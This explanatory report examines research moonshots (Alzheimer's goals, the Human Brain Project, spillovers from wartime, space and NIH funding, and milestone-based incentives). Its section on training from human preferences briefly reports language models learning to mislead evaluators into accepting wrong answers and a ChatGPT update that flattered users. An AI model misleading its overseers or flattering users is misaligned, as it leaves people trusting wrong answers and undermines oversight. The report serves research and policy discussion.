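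The wording of the goal also changed. The list of goals in the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) extends the first goal to related dementias. One page later, when the department assesses the result, it states the aim as "prevent or effectively treat" Alzheimer's, so either one would be enough. A 2026 GAO report lists the goal without a date.

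Most of the drugs that companies tested were based on the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up between brain cells many years before symptoms appear and sets off the damage that follows. There is good evidence for it. Rare inherited mutations that change how the body makes amyloid cause the disease in middle age. People with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene that amyloid comes from, have a lifetime dementia risk above 90%.

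A hypothesis about how a disease starts does not guarantee a treatment, though. If amyloid begins the damage and other processes continue it, removing amyloid after people fall ill may come too late. Several drugs that blocked or cleared amyloid failed in large trials during the 2000s and 2010s. Some researchers complained that companies and grant reviewers kept funding amyloid research anyway, leaving too little money for work on inflammation, infection and blood vessels.

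The 2025 date may have made this concentration on amyloid worse. A new drug usually takes more than a decade to get from the laboratory to approval, so almost any drug available by 2025 had to act on a target that researchers already knew in 2012. Amyloid was the furthest along. A funder who wanted to meet the date had good reason to back it, even if a different target had a better chance of working by 2035.

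In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first amyloid-clearing antibody, aducanumab, because it removed amyloid from the brain. The agency's outside advisers had not been convinced that it helped patients, and its maker dropped it in 2024. A program whose milestone was "a drug that clears amyloid" would have counted aducanumab as a success.

Two later antibodies did slow the disease. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023 after an 18-month trial that compared infusions of the drug with a placebo in about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the treated group by 1.21. The drug slowed decline by 27%, but some doctors doubt that a family would notice a difference of less than half a point. About one treated patient in eight had brain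 swelling or fluid on scans. Donanemab, approved in July 2024, slowed decline by about 29% on the same scale. Neither drug restores lost abilities.

These results support the amyloid hypothesis, because clearing amyloid has some effect, but they also suggest its limits. The department says most people with dementia have more than one kind of damage in the brain. A drug aimed at one kind will not treat the others.

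When the date passed, the department wrote that Alzheimer's was "not yet entirely preventable or treatable", while more than 7 million Americans were living with it. Its examples of progress were the two antibodies, two blood tests that help doctors detect the disease, and more than 80 genetic regions that researchers have linked to it. The program had also broadened by then. In 2021 officials added a sixth goal, reducing risk factors such as high cholesterol and inactivity, and NIH has helped bring more than two dozen drug candidates with a variety of mechanisms into trials. In October 2024, before the deadline, Congress renewed the program for another decade. Lamont and Okafor intended to release a new plan with updated goals in late 2026.

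Missing knowledge again looks like the main cause, but the focus on the favored approach mattered more here than it did for cancer, since more early work on other targets might have produced a second kind of drug by now. Too little money probably played a smaller part. Congress raised research spending a good deal, and since 2016 the National Institutes of Health has sent Congress a yearly estimate of the extra money needed to move toward the plan's goals, but nobody could say how much would be enough to reach them. The lack of an agreed test didn't cause the miss, but it let the department report the miss as significant progress, and no outsider could show that this was wrong.

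### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED audience in 2009 that a computer could simulate the whole human brain within 10 years. He was more cautious in 2012, writing in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that scientists could be running the first simulations by the end of the decade.

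The obvious objection was that nobody can measure the brain's 100 trillion connections. Markram answered that he did not need to, because genes and development follow rules when they build a brain. If researchers could work out those rules, a supercomputer could apply them and fill in the connections.

His team had tried this on a cylinder of rat cortex containing a few tens of thousands of cells. In 2008 they gave the model a simulated electrical pulse, and activity spread between its layers and oscillated as it does in slices of living tissue, although nobody had programmed it to. Simulating a human brain would require scaling up the model more than a million times, on a kind of supercomputer that did not yet exist.

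Many neuroscientists thought a working copy of the brain would explain little. They compared building one to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom and expecting to learn how its software works, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*.

The European Commission was more receptive because it wanted European industry to catch up in computing. It ran a competition for "flagship" projects worth about €1 billion each over 10 years. In January 2013 a 25-person jury, whose names the Commission kept secret, picked Markram's proposal and a project on graphene. Christoph Ebell, later the brain project's executive director, said the process inflated claims. Someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting version, he said, and soon everyone was repeating it, "even the scientists".

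The project's formal goal was less dramatic than the one the public had heard about. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024) quotes the grant proposal, which promised to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project could therefore do what its proposal required and still miss the public goal.

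### The protest and the restructuring

The project started in October 2013. In the spring of 2014 its three-person executive committee, which Markram led, dropped the cognitive neuroscience division, and with it 18 laboratories, from the plan for the second phase. On July 7 more than 150 scientists published *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They criticized an "overly narrow approach", asked for a transparent review and pledged not to apply for the project's partner grants if the Commission refused. More than 800 people eventually signed.

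The threat was serious because the Commission was paying only about half of the €1 billion. The rest was supposed to come through those partner grants, mostly from national agencies.

Gilles Laurent, one of the signatories, and Frégnac, a colleague who had joined the project, set out the scientific objection in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014). They argued that a simulation makes sense only if data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis. Neuroscientists had no detailed map of the connections between neurons, and the project had stated no biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. Supporters pointed out that biologists had once attacked the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems to solve.

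The project's board agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran the Jülich research center in Germany. All but two of the 27 committee members sided with the critics on nearly every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that handed out the money, and that several board members' own projects benefited. Markram also belonged to all the boards that were supposed to advise him.

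In March 2015 the mediators recommended that the project set concrete objectives it could reach in its lifetime, have fewer priorities, bring back cognitive neuroscience and award part of its budget by open competition. The board had already voted in February to replace the executive committee with a larger body, and the project later accepted the other recommendations. Markram blamed the field, saying some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

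The Commission's own reviewers had assessed the project that same winter. The Human Brain Project (2015) told its funders that the assessment was positive and that the project had met many of its first-year goals. According to The Scientist, the same reviewers warned the project to avoid "at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". Early goals like these are weak protection, because the project was meeting many of them while much of its field was refusing to take part.

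### What the project delivered

The project stopped funding research in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Its main product is EBRAINS, an online platform that gives researchers brain data, models, software and computing time, and includes an atlas with three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* also describes a detailed map of about 5 million neurons in one part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The whole brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons. Doctors at 11 French hospitals are running a trial with 356 patients to test whether a computer model of a patient's own brain helps surgeons find where epileptic seizures start.

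Opinions of the result depend on which goal people judge it against. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the Commission, were strongly positive. They reported that it beat its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, particularly those counting institutions that used or contributed to EBRAINS. Those counts show that researchers find the platform useful, and the Commission gave it another €38 million to run until 2026. But the counts don't measure how much better anyone understands the brain, which the panel conceded was "still not fully understood". Frégnac said more bluntly that he saw only "bits of the brain".

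Press accounts mostly blame poor management, which does explain the revolt. The graphene project, chosen in the same competition, gave all its sub-project leaders a seat on the board and caused little controversy. It also had an easier job: finding commercial uses for a material that scientists already understood. Better managers would have kept more neuroscientists and more national money in the brain project, but they still could not have simulated a brain because the necessary data did not exist.

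The project was also short of money. It received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, instead of €1 billion. But its troubles caused part of that shortfall by making national agencies reluctant to become partners.

The project also lacked a usable test. Markram proposed connecting the virtual brain to a virtual body, teaching it skills and judging whether it was intelligent, but the project could run that test only after it had built the whole brain, far too late to correct a mistake. Of the three programs, this one came closest to having all five problems, and missing knowledge alone would have been enough to make it miss its promised date.

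### Do missions only work for engineering?

In their book *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), the Swedish economists Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula use the War on Cancer as evidence in a much wider case against missions. They argue that missions cannot solve "wicked" problems, meaning complex ones that cut across many areas of policy. Like Foray and colleagues, they point out that problems such as homelessness and cancer lack Apollo's clear end point. They also argue that policymakers lack the information to plan a route, and that interest groups capture the money. They think too little was known about cancer in 1971 to design a mission at all. They want governments to set fair rules and let many entrepreneurs experiment.

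Applied to research, the argument is that missions suit engineering, where people know the principles and have to build the thing, but fail at discovery, where they don't yet know what to look for. The economist Richard Nelson had made a similar point. His 1977 book contrasted the Moon landing with America's failure to fix its poorest neighborhoods, and in 2011 he wrote that the obstacle to fixing them was less political than a lack of clear paths to a solution, given what people knew.

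Mariana Mazzucato, the economist who has done most to promote missions, accepts part of this. "Nelson was right", she wrote in 2021, but she concluded that wicked problems need a different kind of mission, one that changes many sectors of the economy together. She also rejects the claim that self-interested officials will spoil such programs, arguing that the economists who make it assumed the self-interest without evidence. Henrekson and colleagues reply that reforming several interdependent sectors at once is already a very large challenge, and that they can't see how it answers Nelson. Their argument is stronger on the research question, because a broader mission may help a new technology spread but doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has.

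John Ngai, who directs NIH's BRAIN Initiative, argues that big science can gather data and build tools without promising a moonshot, especially when the steps toward the larger goal are uncertain. His own program is an example. When American neuroscientists attacked the initiative in 2013, officials put it on hold and asked 15 brain experts to redesign it. After a year of work that included public workshops, the experts proposed that teams compete to build tools to measure and stimulate the brain. The initiative avoided a revolt like the one in Europe, and it has no deadline for understanding the brain.

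The critics offer less evidence about research than their conclusion suggests, because two of the three historical cases in their essay concern housing. One of the housing programs also met its target. Sweden set out in 1965 to build a million homes in 10 years and built 1,006,000. Mazzucato and her co-authors call the program broadly successful. Henrekson and colleagues call it overrated, because builders paid little attention to quality, about 20,000 apartments stood empty in the early 1970s, and crime later rose in many of the new suburbs. The two sides disagree about whether the number of homes was the right measure of success.

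Henrekson and colleagues also picked cases that had failed or that they thought others overrated, and they say they do not aim to generalize from these alone. Choosing failures is as misleading as remembering only Apollo.

Engineering is also hard to separate from discovery. The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laser with a clear physical test of success, missed its 2012 deadline by a decade. The genome project differed from the three failures in that its planners could say in 1990 which maps and tools they needed by 1995, and why the final sequence depended on them. Nobody could have written such a list for a cure for cancer in 1971. A funder can ask for that list before spending anything, without first deciding whether the work counts as engineering.

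The best defense of an unrealistic date may be that it raises money for research that would not otherwise happen. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, doubts that the project would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". This is hard to test because, as *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* in Issues in Science and Technology points out, judging a moonshot requires knowing what would have happened without it, and nobody has a reliable way to find out.

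The same article describes how a surge of money can later harm a field. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Laboratories had hired many young researchers, most of whom could not find permanent posts, and a much smaller share of grant applications succeeded. Scientists in that position tend to propose safe projects, which is bad for a field that still lacks the basic knowledge it needs to reach its goal.

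## What did the programs produce that nobody had planned?

A program that misses its deadline can still repay its cost through spillovers. Supporters of the War on Cancer credit it with much of modern molecular biology, and politicians who call for new moonshots often assume that Apollo made American industry more productive. Economists have measured some of these effects, and the results vary widely between programs.

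### Why spillovers are hard to measure

Spillovers appear in other fields, often decades after the research was funded. Estimating them for a single project can quickly become impossible, according to Issues in Science and Technology. In 1977 the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues estimated that industrial innovations earned a median return of 25% for the firms that paid for them and 56% for society as a whole. The gap gives a rough idea of the spillover. But the sample was small, the figures depend on guesses such as how soon a competitor would have come up with the same invention, and Mansfield himself urged caution.

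Funders also tend to choose fields that already look promising. If publications on a disease double after a grant program starts, the field may have been about to grow anyway. Government money can also displace money that firms would have spent on the same work. The best studies therefore use funding that reached a place or a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

Even a careful study of this kind only compares a field that received more money with one that received less. A funder also needs to know what the money would have produced in its best alternative use, which almost no study estimates.

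### What wartime research left behind

The largest measured effects come from OSRD, the American wartime research office. Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-Started* that OSRD-funded inventions helped technology clusters grow across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

*World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes an earlier version of Gross and Sampat's study. They matched OSRD's contracts to patent records, then compared the counties and technologies that received most of its money with those that received less. In the favored counties, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its prewar level after it, and later began a long climb. An evaluator who checked a few years after the war would have found no lasting effect. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies OSRD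 had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. In communications and electronics manufacturing, a doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65% higher employment in the 1970s.

Most of the growth was in counties that already patented heavily in those technologies before the war, so OSRD strengthened existing clusters and widened the gap between them and the rest of the country. Cold War defense spending also went to many of the same industries. Some of it came because of the laboratories that OSRD had built up, but some would probably have come anyway, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two.

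Gross and Sampat also studied OSRD's medical committee, which spent about $400 million in 2024 dollars on 590 contracts. Their paper, *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (NBER, 2025), classifies research subjects as existing or new, depending on whether the number of prewar publications on them was above or below the median. Publications on the existing subjects that the committee supported peaked in 1946 at about 40% above their 1930 level, then fell by 1970 to roughly their 1940 level. Publications on the new subjects it supported had nearly doubled by the early 1950s and were still about 60% above their 1930 level in 1970.

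The contrast suggests that urgent funding does more lasting good in a young field, where it pays for the first tools and methods. In an established field, it may mostly bring forward work that scientists would have done later. This evidence is not conclusive, because doubling is easier from a small base and the committee may have picked some new subjects because they were about to grow. The effect also reached beyond publications, as drug companies in the 1950s introduced one to two more drugs a year in the categories the committee had focused on than in others.

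NIH also took over the committee's last 46 contracts, which effectively started the agency's grants program, according to Sampat in *Taking Stock*. NIH hired Cassius Van Slyke, a health official recovering from a heart attack, to run the program and told him it would never take more than two hours a day. The agency's annual budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965.

Van Slyke promised scientists that the government would not direct their work. He wrote that during the war, "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed" to reach specific objectives quickly. The program lost those discoveries, but no estimate of what it produced includes the loss.

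### Apollo's smaller effect

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, looked for similar effects from the space race and found only modest ones. The main difficulty in measuring them was that NASA was in a hurry and hired firms that already had the right skills and might have grown anyway.

To identify those skills without relying on NASA's choices, the two economists read declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. The patents showed which industries in which counties were already well placed to work on space. The economists compared these with other industries and counties, using data from 1947 to 1992.

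In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the favored industries grew by roughly 35 to 50%. He said the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more without becoming more productive, and the effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Whalley estimated that each dollar of spending added about 30 cents of output.

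That last figure is fragile. An earlier draft, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), estimated about $1.60 per dollar, which is typical of government spending in general. Both versions find that the technology did not spread to nearby firms. According to the draft, the method also misses research at universities and at NASA's own centers, benefits abroad, and anything outside manufacturing. It would capture little of the value of better weather forecasts from satellites, for example.

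Kantor's explanation is that Apollo's engineers combined existing ideas and developed them faster, without adding much new knowledge. NASA's spending fits this. In 1965, private contractors employed 90% of the people working on its programs, and universities employed 1.7%. By contrast, OSRD's largest research effort, on radar, centered on an MIT laboratory that employed over 4,000 people at its peak (Gross and Sampat 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*). Still, economists mainly measured patents for OSRD and output and productivity for Apollo, so part of the difference between the two programs may come from what they measured.

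### Research money rarely stays on target

NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, so its record shows how much spillover a funder can expect without a mission. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured this spillover using chance variation in how NIH awards grants.

Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is about as good as one just below it. If ten applications from one research area score near the cutoff, about five should receive money. When seven do, the area has received a windfall that has little to do with its prospects. Azoulay and his co-authors compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls, then followed citations from company patents back to the research.

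"Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting" found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, after allowing for any company research that the public money displaced. Half of the patents that came from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so judging grants only by their effect on the target disease would have missed those patents.

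Patents are an imperfect measure because a few are worth a great deal and most are worth little. Sampat, who worked on the study, adds that new drugs are not the same as better health, and that much of what NIH pays for never leads to a patent.

Publications cross disease boundaries even more often. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, used a machine-learning model to sort 1.25 million publications from about 91,000 NIH grants into the agency's categories. In 70% of cases, the publication belonged to at least one category that the grant did not. This fell to 58% after the researchers merged nearly identical categories. Two experts classified a small sample by hand and agreed with the model on 18 of the 19 publications it had marked as crossing into another disease.

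Grants from targeted calls, in which NIH sets money aside for a narrow topic, were slightly more likely than others to produce such publications, and grants for clinical research were less likely.

HIV is a good test of whether targeting works, because for many years NIH reserved about a tenth of its budget for AIDS research. *Research-targeting, spillovers, and the direction of science* (Yaqub, Coburn and Moore, 2024) examined spillovers from this funding. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) looked at 337,573 pairs of grants and publications for four diseases and found that most of the publications related to a disease other than the one the grant was for. Summarizing these two studies and Aslan's, Coburn writes in *Why researchers change direction* that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time.

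These counts are a poor measure of value, since a minor paper in an unexpected category counts as much as a breakthrough. Some crossings are also unsurprising. People with HIV often catch tuberculosis, so HIV grants will naturally fund some tuberculosis research. But the studies show that ordinary grants produce many spillovers too, so a mission deserves extra credit only for spillovers beyond what ordinary grants would have produced.

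### What cancer money did for HIV research

The War on Cancer's search for human tumor viruses helped scientists understand retroviruses, which store their genes as RNA and copy them into DNA inside the cells they infect. The search did not lead to the cure by 1976 that its promoters had promised.

In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The National Cancer Institute's virus program then supplied the enzyme to laboratories in bulk. Biologists used it to turn a cell's RNA messages into DNA, which they could clone and study. Fifty years later, laboratories used the same reaction to test people for COVID-19.

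Research on tumor viruses also changed how scientists understood cancer. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from the chicken's own normal DNA. This meant that cancer could begin with a cell's own genes. Scientists found another such gene in a mouse leukemia virus, and its human counterpart turned out to drive one form of leukemia. The drug Gleevec, which the US approved in 2001, blocks the faulty protein that this gene helps make.

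HIV research gained the most. In 1976 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute learned to keep human T cells, a type of white blood cell, growing in culture. In 1980 it used this method to find the first retrovirus known to infect people. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases the following year. In 1983 a team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris grew cells from a patient and found a new retrovirus by testing for reverse transcriptase, the enzyme retroviruses use to copy their genes into DNA. Gallo's laboratory then helped show that the virus caused AIDS, and by March 1985 there was a blood test for the virus. The first AIDS drug, AZT, works by blocking reverse transcriptase. A chemist had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, but it did not work.

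If AIDS had appeared 15 years earlier, scientists would have had almost none of these tools. But it is less clear how much credit the War on Cancer deserves for them. Temin and Baltimore made their discovery more than a year before Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, and AZT was older still. The virus program dated from the 1960s, although the Act let it expand. Many of the scientists involved also held ordinary research grants and might have done similar work without a national campaign. Sampat lists the War on Cancer among the large targeted programs that researchers have barely studied, so nobody has an estimate of its spillovers to compare with the one for NIH grants.

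### Do spillovers justify a missed goal?

Suppose a mission has probability *p* of reaching a goal worth *G*, and its spillovers are worth *S*. The best alternative use of the money is worth *A*, including its own spillovers. Choosing the mission makes sense if *pG* + *S* is greater than *A*. If the mission then fails, it was worth more than the alternative only if *S* is greater than *A*. The original choice could still have been right, because the chance of success had value at the time. But people who defend a failed mission by its spillovers usually describe *S* and leave out *A*.

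Spillovers can make a failed mission look like a better use of money than it was. At the rate Azoulay and his co-authors found, $100 million in NIH grants would lead to about 27 private patents. If a failed mission cost the same and led to 20, its supporters could point to 20 real spillovers, but ordinary grants would have produced more patents for the same money.

Moving scientists to a mission also costs money. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes substantial funding to persuade a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. Targeted grants may make up for this by attracting more productive scientists, but Sampat notes that the grants' advantage disappears after accounting for differences between scientists and fields.

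The search for an HIV vaccine is a better example than most for people who defend programs that miss their goals. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing a vaccine within 10 years. In 2004, according to a White House review, officials moved the date from 2007 to 2010, and they missed that one too. But Harris (2021) argues in *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development* that what scientists learned from the failures was the critical foundation for the COVID-19 vaccines.

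If Harris is right, the benefit could easily exceed everything spent on HIV vaccines, because the COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives. Scientists might still have learned the same lessons from other viruses, or learned them sooner if the money had gone directly to coronavirus research. But few funders would have spent that much on coronaviruses before 2020, so the HIV program looks better when compared with what they would realistically have funded instead.

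Many accounts of spillovers also come from people who received the money. In January 2026, when federal HIV funding was under threat, leading HIV researchers described its benefits for other diseases in a commentary covered by the HIV magazine POZ. Such examples can be sound. An older list, *Research on AIDS Benefits Efforts Against Other Diseases*, includes a drug that doctors first tested on HIV patients with a rare cancer and that later proved effective against hepatitis C. But nobody can list the benefits that would have come from the grants NIH never made.

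Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value completing it. By that standard Apollo can be a success without any spillovers, and Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that its geopolitical benefits were real. A mission that fails lacks that value, so its spillovers alone must be worth more than the alternative.

### Training on human preferences

People argue about how large the spillovers from medical and space research were, but with alignment research they also argue about whether a spillover did more harm than good. A method that makes an AI system follow its users' intentions also makes it more useful, which attracts money that speeds up progress in capabilities. That leaves less time to solve the harder alignment problems.

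The main example is a 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to earn as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody can write a formula that rewards exactly the right behavior, and a system that pursues the wrong formula may do things its designers never wanted. The paper had partly practical motives, but it also described better communication of goals as a step toward safer AI.

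The researchers let people compare behavior instead of writing a formula. A person watched two clips of the system, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

A one-point lead in predicted reward means a 73% chance that a person will prefer that clip. The system trained to earn more predicted reward, people compared new clips, and the cycle repeated. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

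OpenAI later applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. A language model without this training continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a set of models trained with it to follow instructions. People preferred the smallest model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

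Critics argue that RLHF gave companies what they needed to turn language models into a mass product. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Microsoft soon announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Google hurried to release its own chatbot. On this view, alignment researchers helped start a race they wanted to slow down. Critics add that RLHF rewards answers people approve of, so it can make a model look safer than it is. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) responds to this kind of problem with a general rule that safety researchers should avoid work that mainly improves general capabilities.

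Christiano defended the decision in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to build the simple solution before they could make progress on the problems it leaves unsolved, and that holding it back might have hidden how capable the models already were and made the later shock more sudden. But he also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

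Much of the disagreement depends on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF. Other researchers had trained systems on human feedback before 2017, and any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a strong reason to try it. If the 2017 paper brought RLHF forward by only a year, it probably sped up the commercial race by a year at most. Christiano's defenders can use this argument to minimize the harm, but it also limits the safety benefit to about a year's head start.

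Since then RLHF has become standard, and its limits as a safety method have become clearer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that the training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers on difficult reading and programming tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

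RLHF now matters less to the growth of capabilities. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, rather than answers that people prefer. But chatbot revenue and the investment that followed ChatGPT helped pay for that work, so the critics' main complaint still has force.

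## Does paying for milestones help or harm exploratory research?

Many spillovers begin with unplanned leads, and milestone payments give scientists a reason to ignore them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that extended his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have stopped abruptly if he hadn't had strong results by the end of the grant. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. Nobody knows how many scientists in his position took their reviewers' advice.

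### Manso's model of the gamble

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a mathematical model of this choice. A researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one, or do very little. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the known one. The funder sees the results but not the method, so it can pay only for results.

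Suppose each period is a year and the known method works in half of all years. The new method has an even chance of being good, in which case it works 80% of the time, or useless, in which case it never works. Its chance of working in the first year is therefore 40%. If it works, the researcher knows it is good and keeps using it. If it fails, the chance that it is good drops from one in two to one in six, and the researcher should go back to the known method. On average, this plan produces

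0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

successes in two years, against 1 for using the known method twice. The advantage grows with time, because the researcher can go on using a good method once it is found. Over ten years the same plan produces about 6 successes against 5.

What the researcher earns depends on how the funder pays. This table gives average earnings if each success that counts is worth $100,000.

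| What the funder pays for | Known method both years | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| Every success, but the grant ends if the first year fails | $75,000 | $72,000 |
| Success in the second year only | $50,000 | $62,000 |

Adding a go/no-go milestone after the first year makes the known method pay better, even though the new one would produce more successes. Without that milestone, paying for every success favors the new method so slightly that the advantage would disappear if the new method took a bit more effort. Paying only for second-year success lets the researcher fail in the first year without losing pay. It also gives the researcher a reason to work that year, because someone who did nothing would start the second year with only the known method and expect to earn $50,000. A flat salary would also remove the penalty for failure, but it would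 leave no financial reason to work.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success, because the known method is the most likely way to achieve one. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is unlikely to succeed, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because that failure is the best available evidence that the researcher tried something new.

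The funder also has to keep its promise. A series of short contracts works as well as one long contract for getting researchers to use the known method. Short contracts cost more when the goal is exploration, and in some cases they can't motivate it. The researcher also needs feedback to decide whether to switch methods in the second period. A milestone review can therefore help exploration by showing whether a method works, but harm it by putting the researcher's funding at risk.

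According to Manso, the threat of ending a project's funding early helps if the main danger is that researchers will do too little, but does harm if the main danger is that they will play safe. Most of these results assume that an early success cannot be spectacular. Manso notes that if it could be, the funder might do well to reward it.

### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the model's predictions in experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, players ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, color, and sugar and lemon content. They received a letter in which the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, but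 only with a very different recipe.

The players did not choose how they were paid. Ederer and Manso assigned them at random to one of five schemes.

| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
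| Half of profits from rounds 11–20, with a payment to players whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

Players who were paid only from later profits explored the most and had the highest average profits. Players on a fixed wage also explored, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept good notes on their choices and results, compared with 82% of those paid from later profits. The last-round figures exclude players whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the group without the payment and 27% of the group with it.

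The harm from the threat of an early end depended on where the cutoff was set. Players could reach the required 800 francs, the game's currency, by following the old manager's recipe, and Ederer and Manso acknowledge that their prediction depends on this. A milestone that the known method cannot meet would not push anyone toward that method. ARPA-E's storage target of $100 per kilowatt-hour was closer to this kind of milestone, because meeting it required a large drop in costs.

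The experiment shows that the incentives work as Manso predicted when little is at stake. Players earned about $24 for an hour, and there was a better location to find. A scientist may risk a career by spending years looking for a method that doesn't exist.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Azoulay and colleagues looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute usually appointed its investigators for five years and renewed most of them at least once. It gave those it dropped two more years of funding to wind down. The institute ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Strong results clearly improved a scientist's chances only at the second review. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for a project with defined deliverables.

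The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still needed grants, mostly from NIH. The economists estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from traits such as career age, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. Then they gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists and compared how each group's output changed.

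Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Their output tracked the comparison group's for about three years and separated only after four or five, so a funder who checked at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

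The groups may have differed from the start, because the institute picks its scientists and universities nominate them. Its investigators already had more NIH money than the prizewinners, and their output was higher in the years just before appointment. Weighting corrects only for differences the economists could measure, and a committee of experts may notice promise that doesn't show up in citation counts. The extra failures are some evidence against this explanation, since picking more talented people should not produce more weak papers. But the committee could have picked people who were already about to take more risks.

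Howard Hughes scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore supports the combination of time, freedom, feedback and funding, but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

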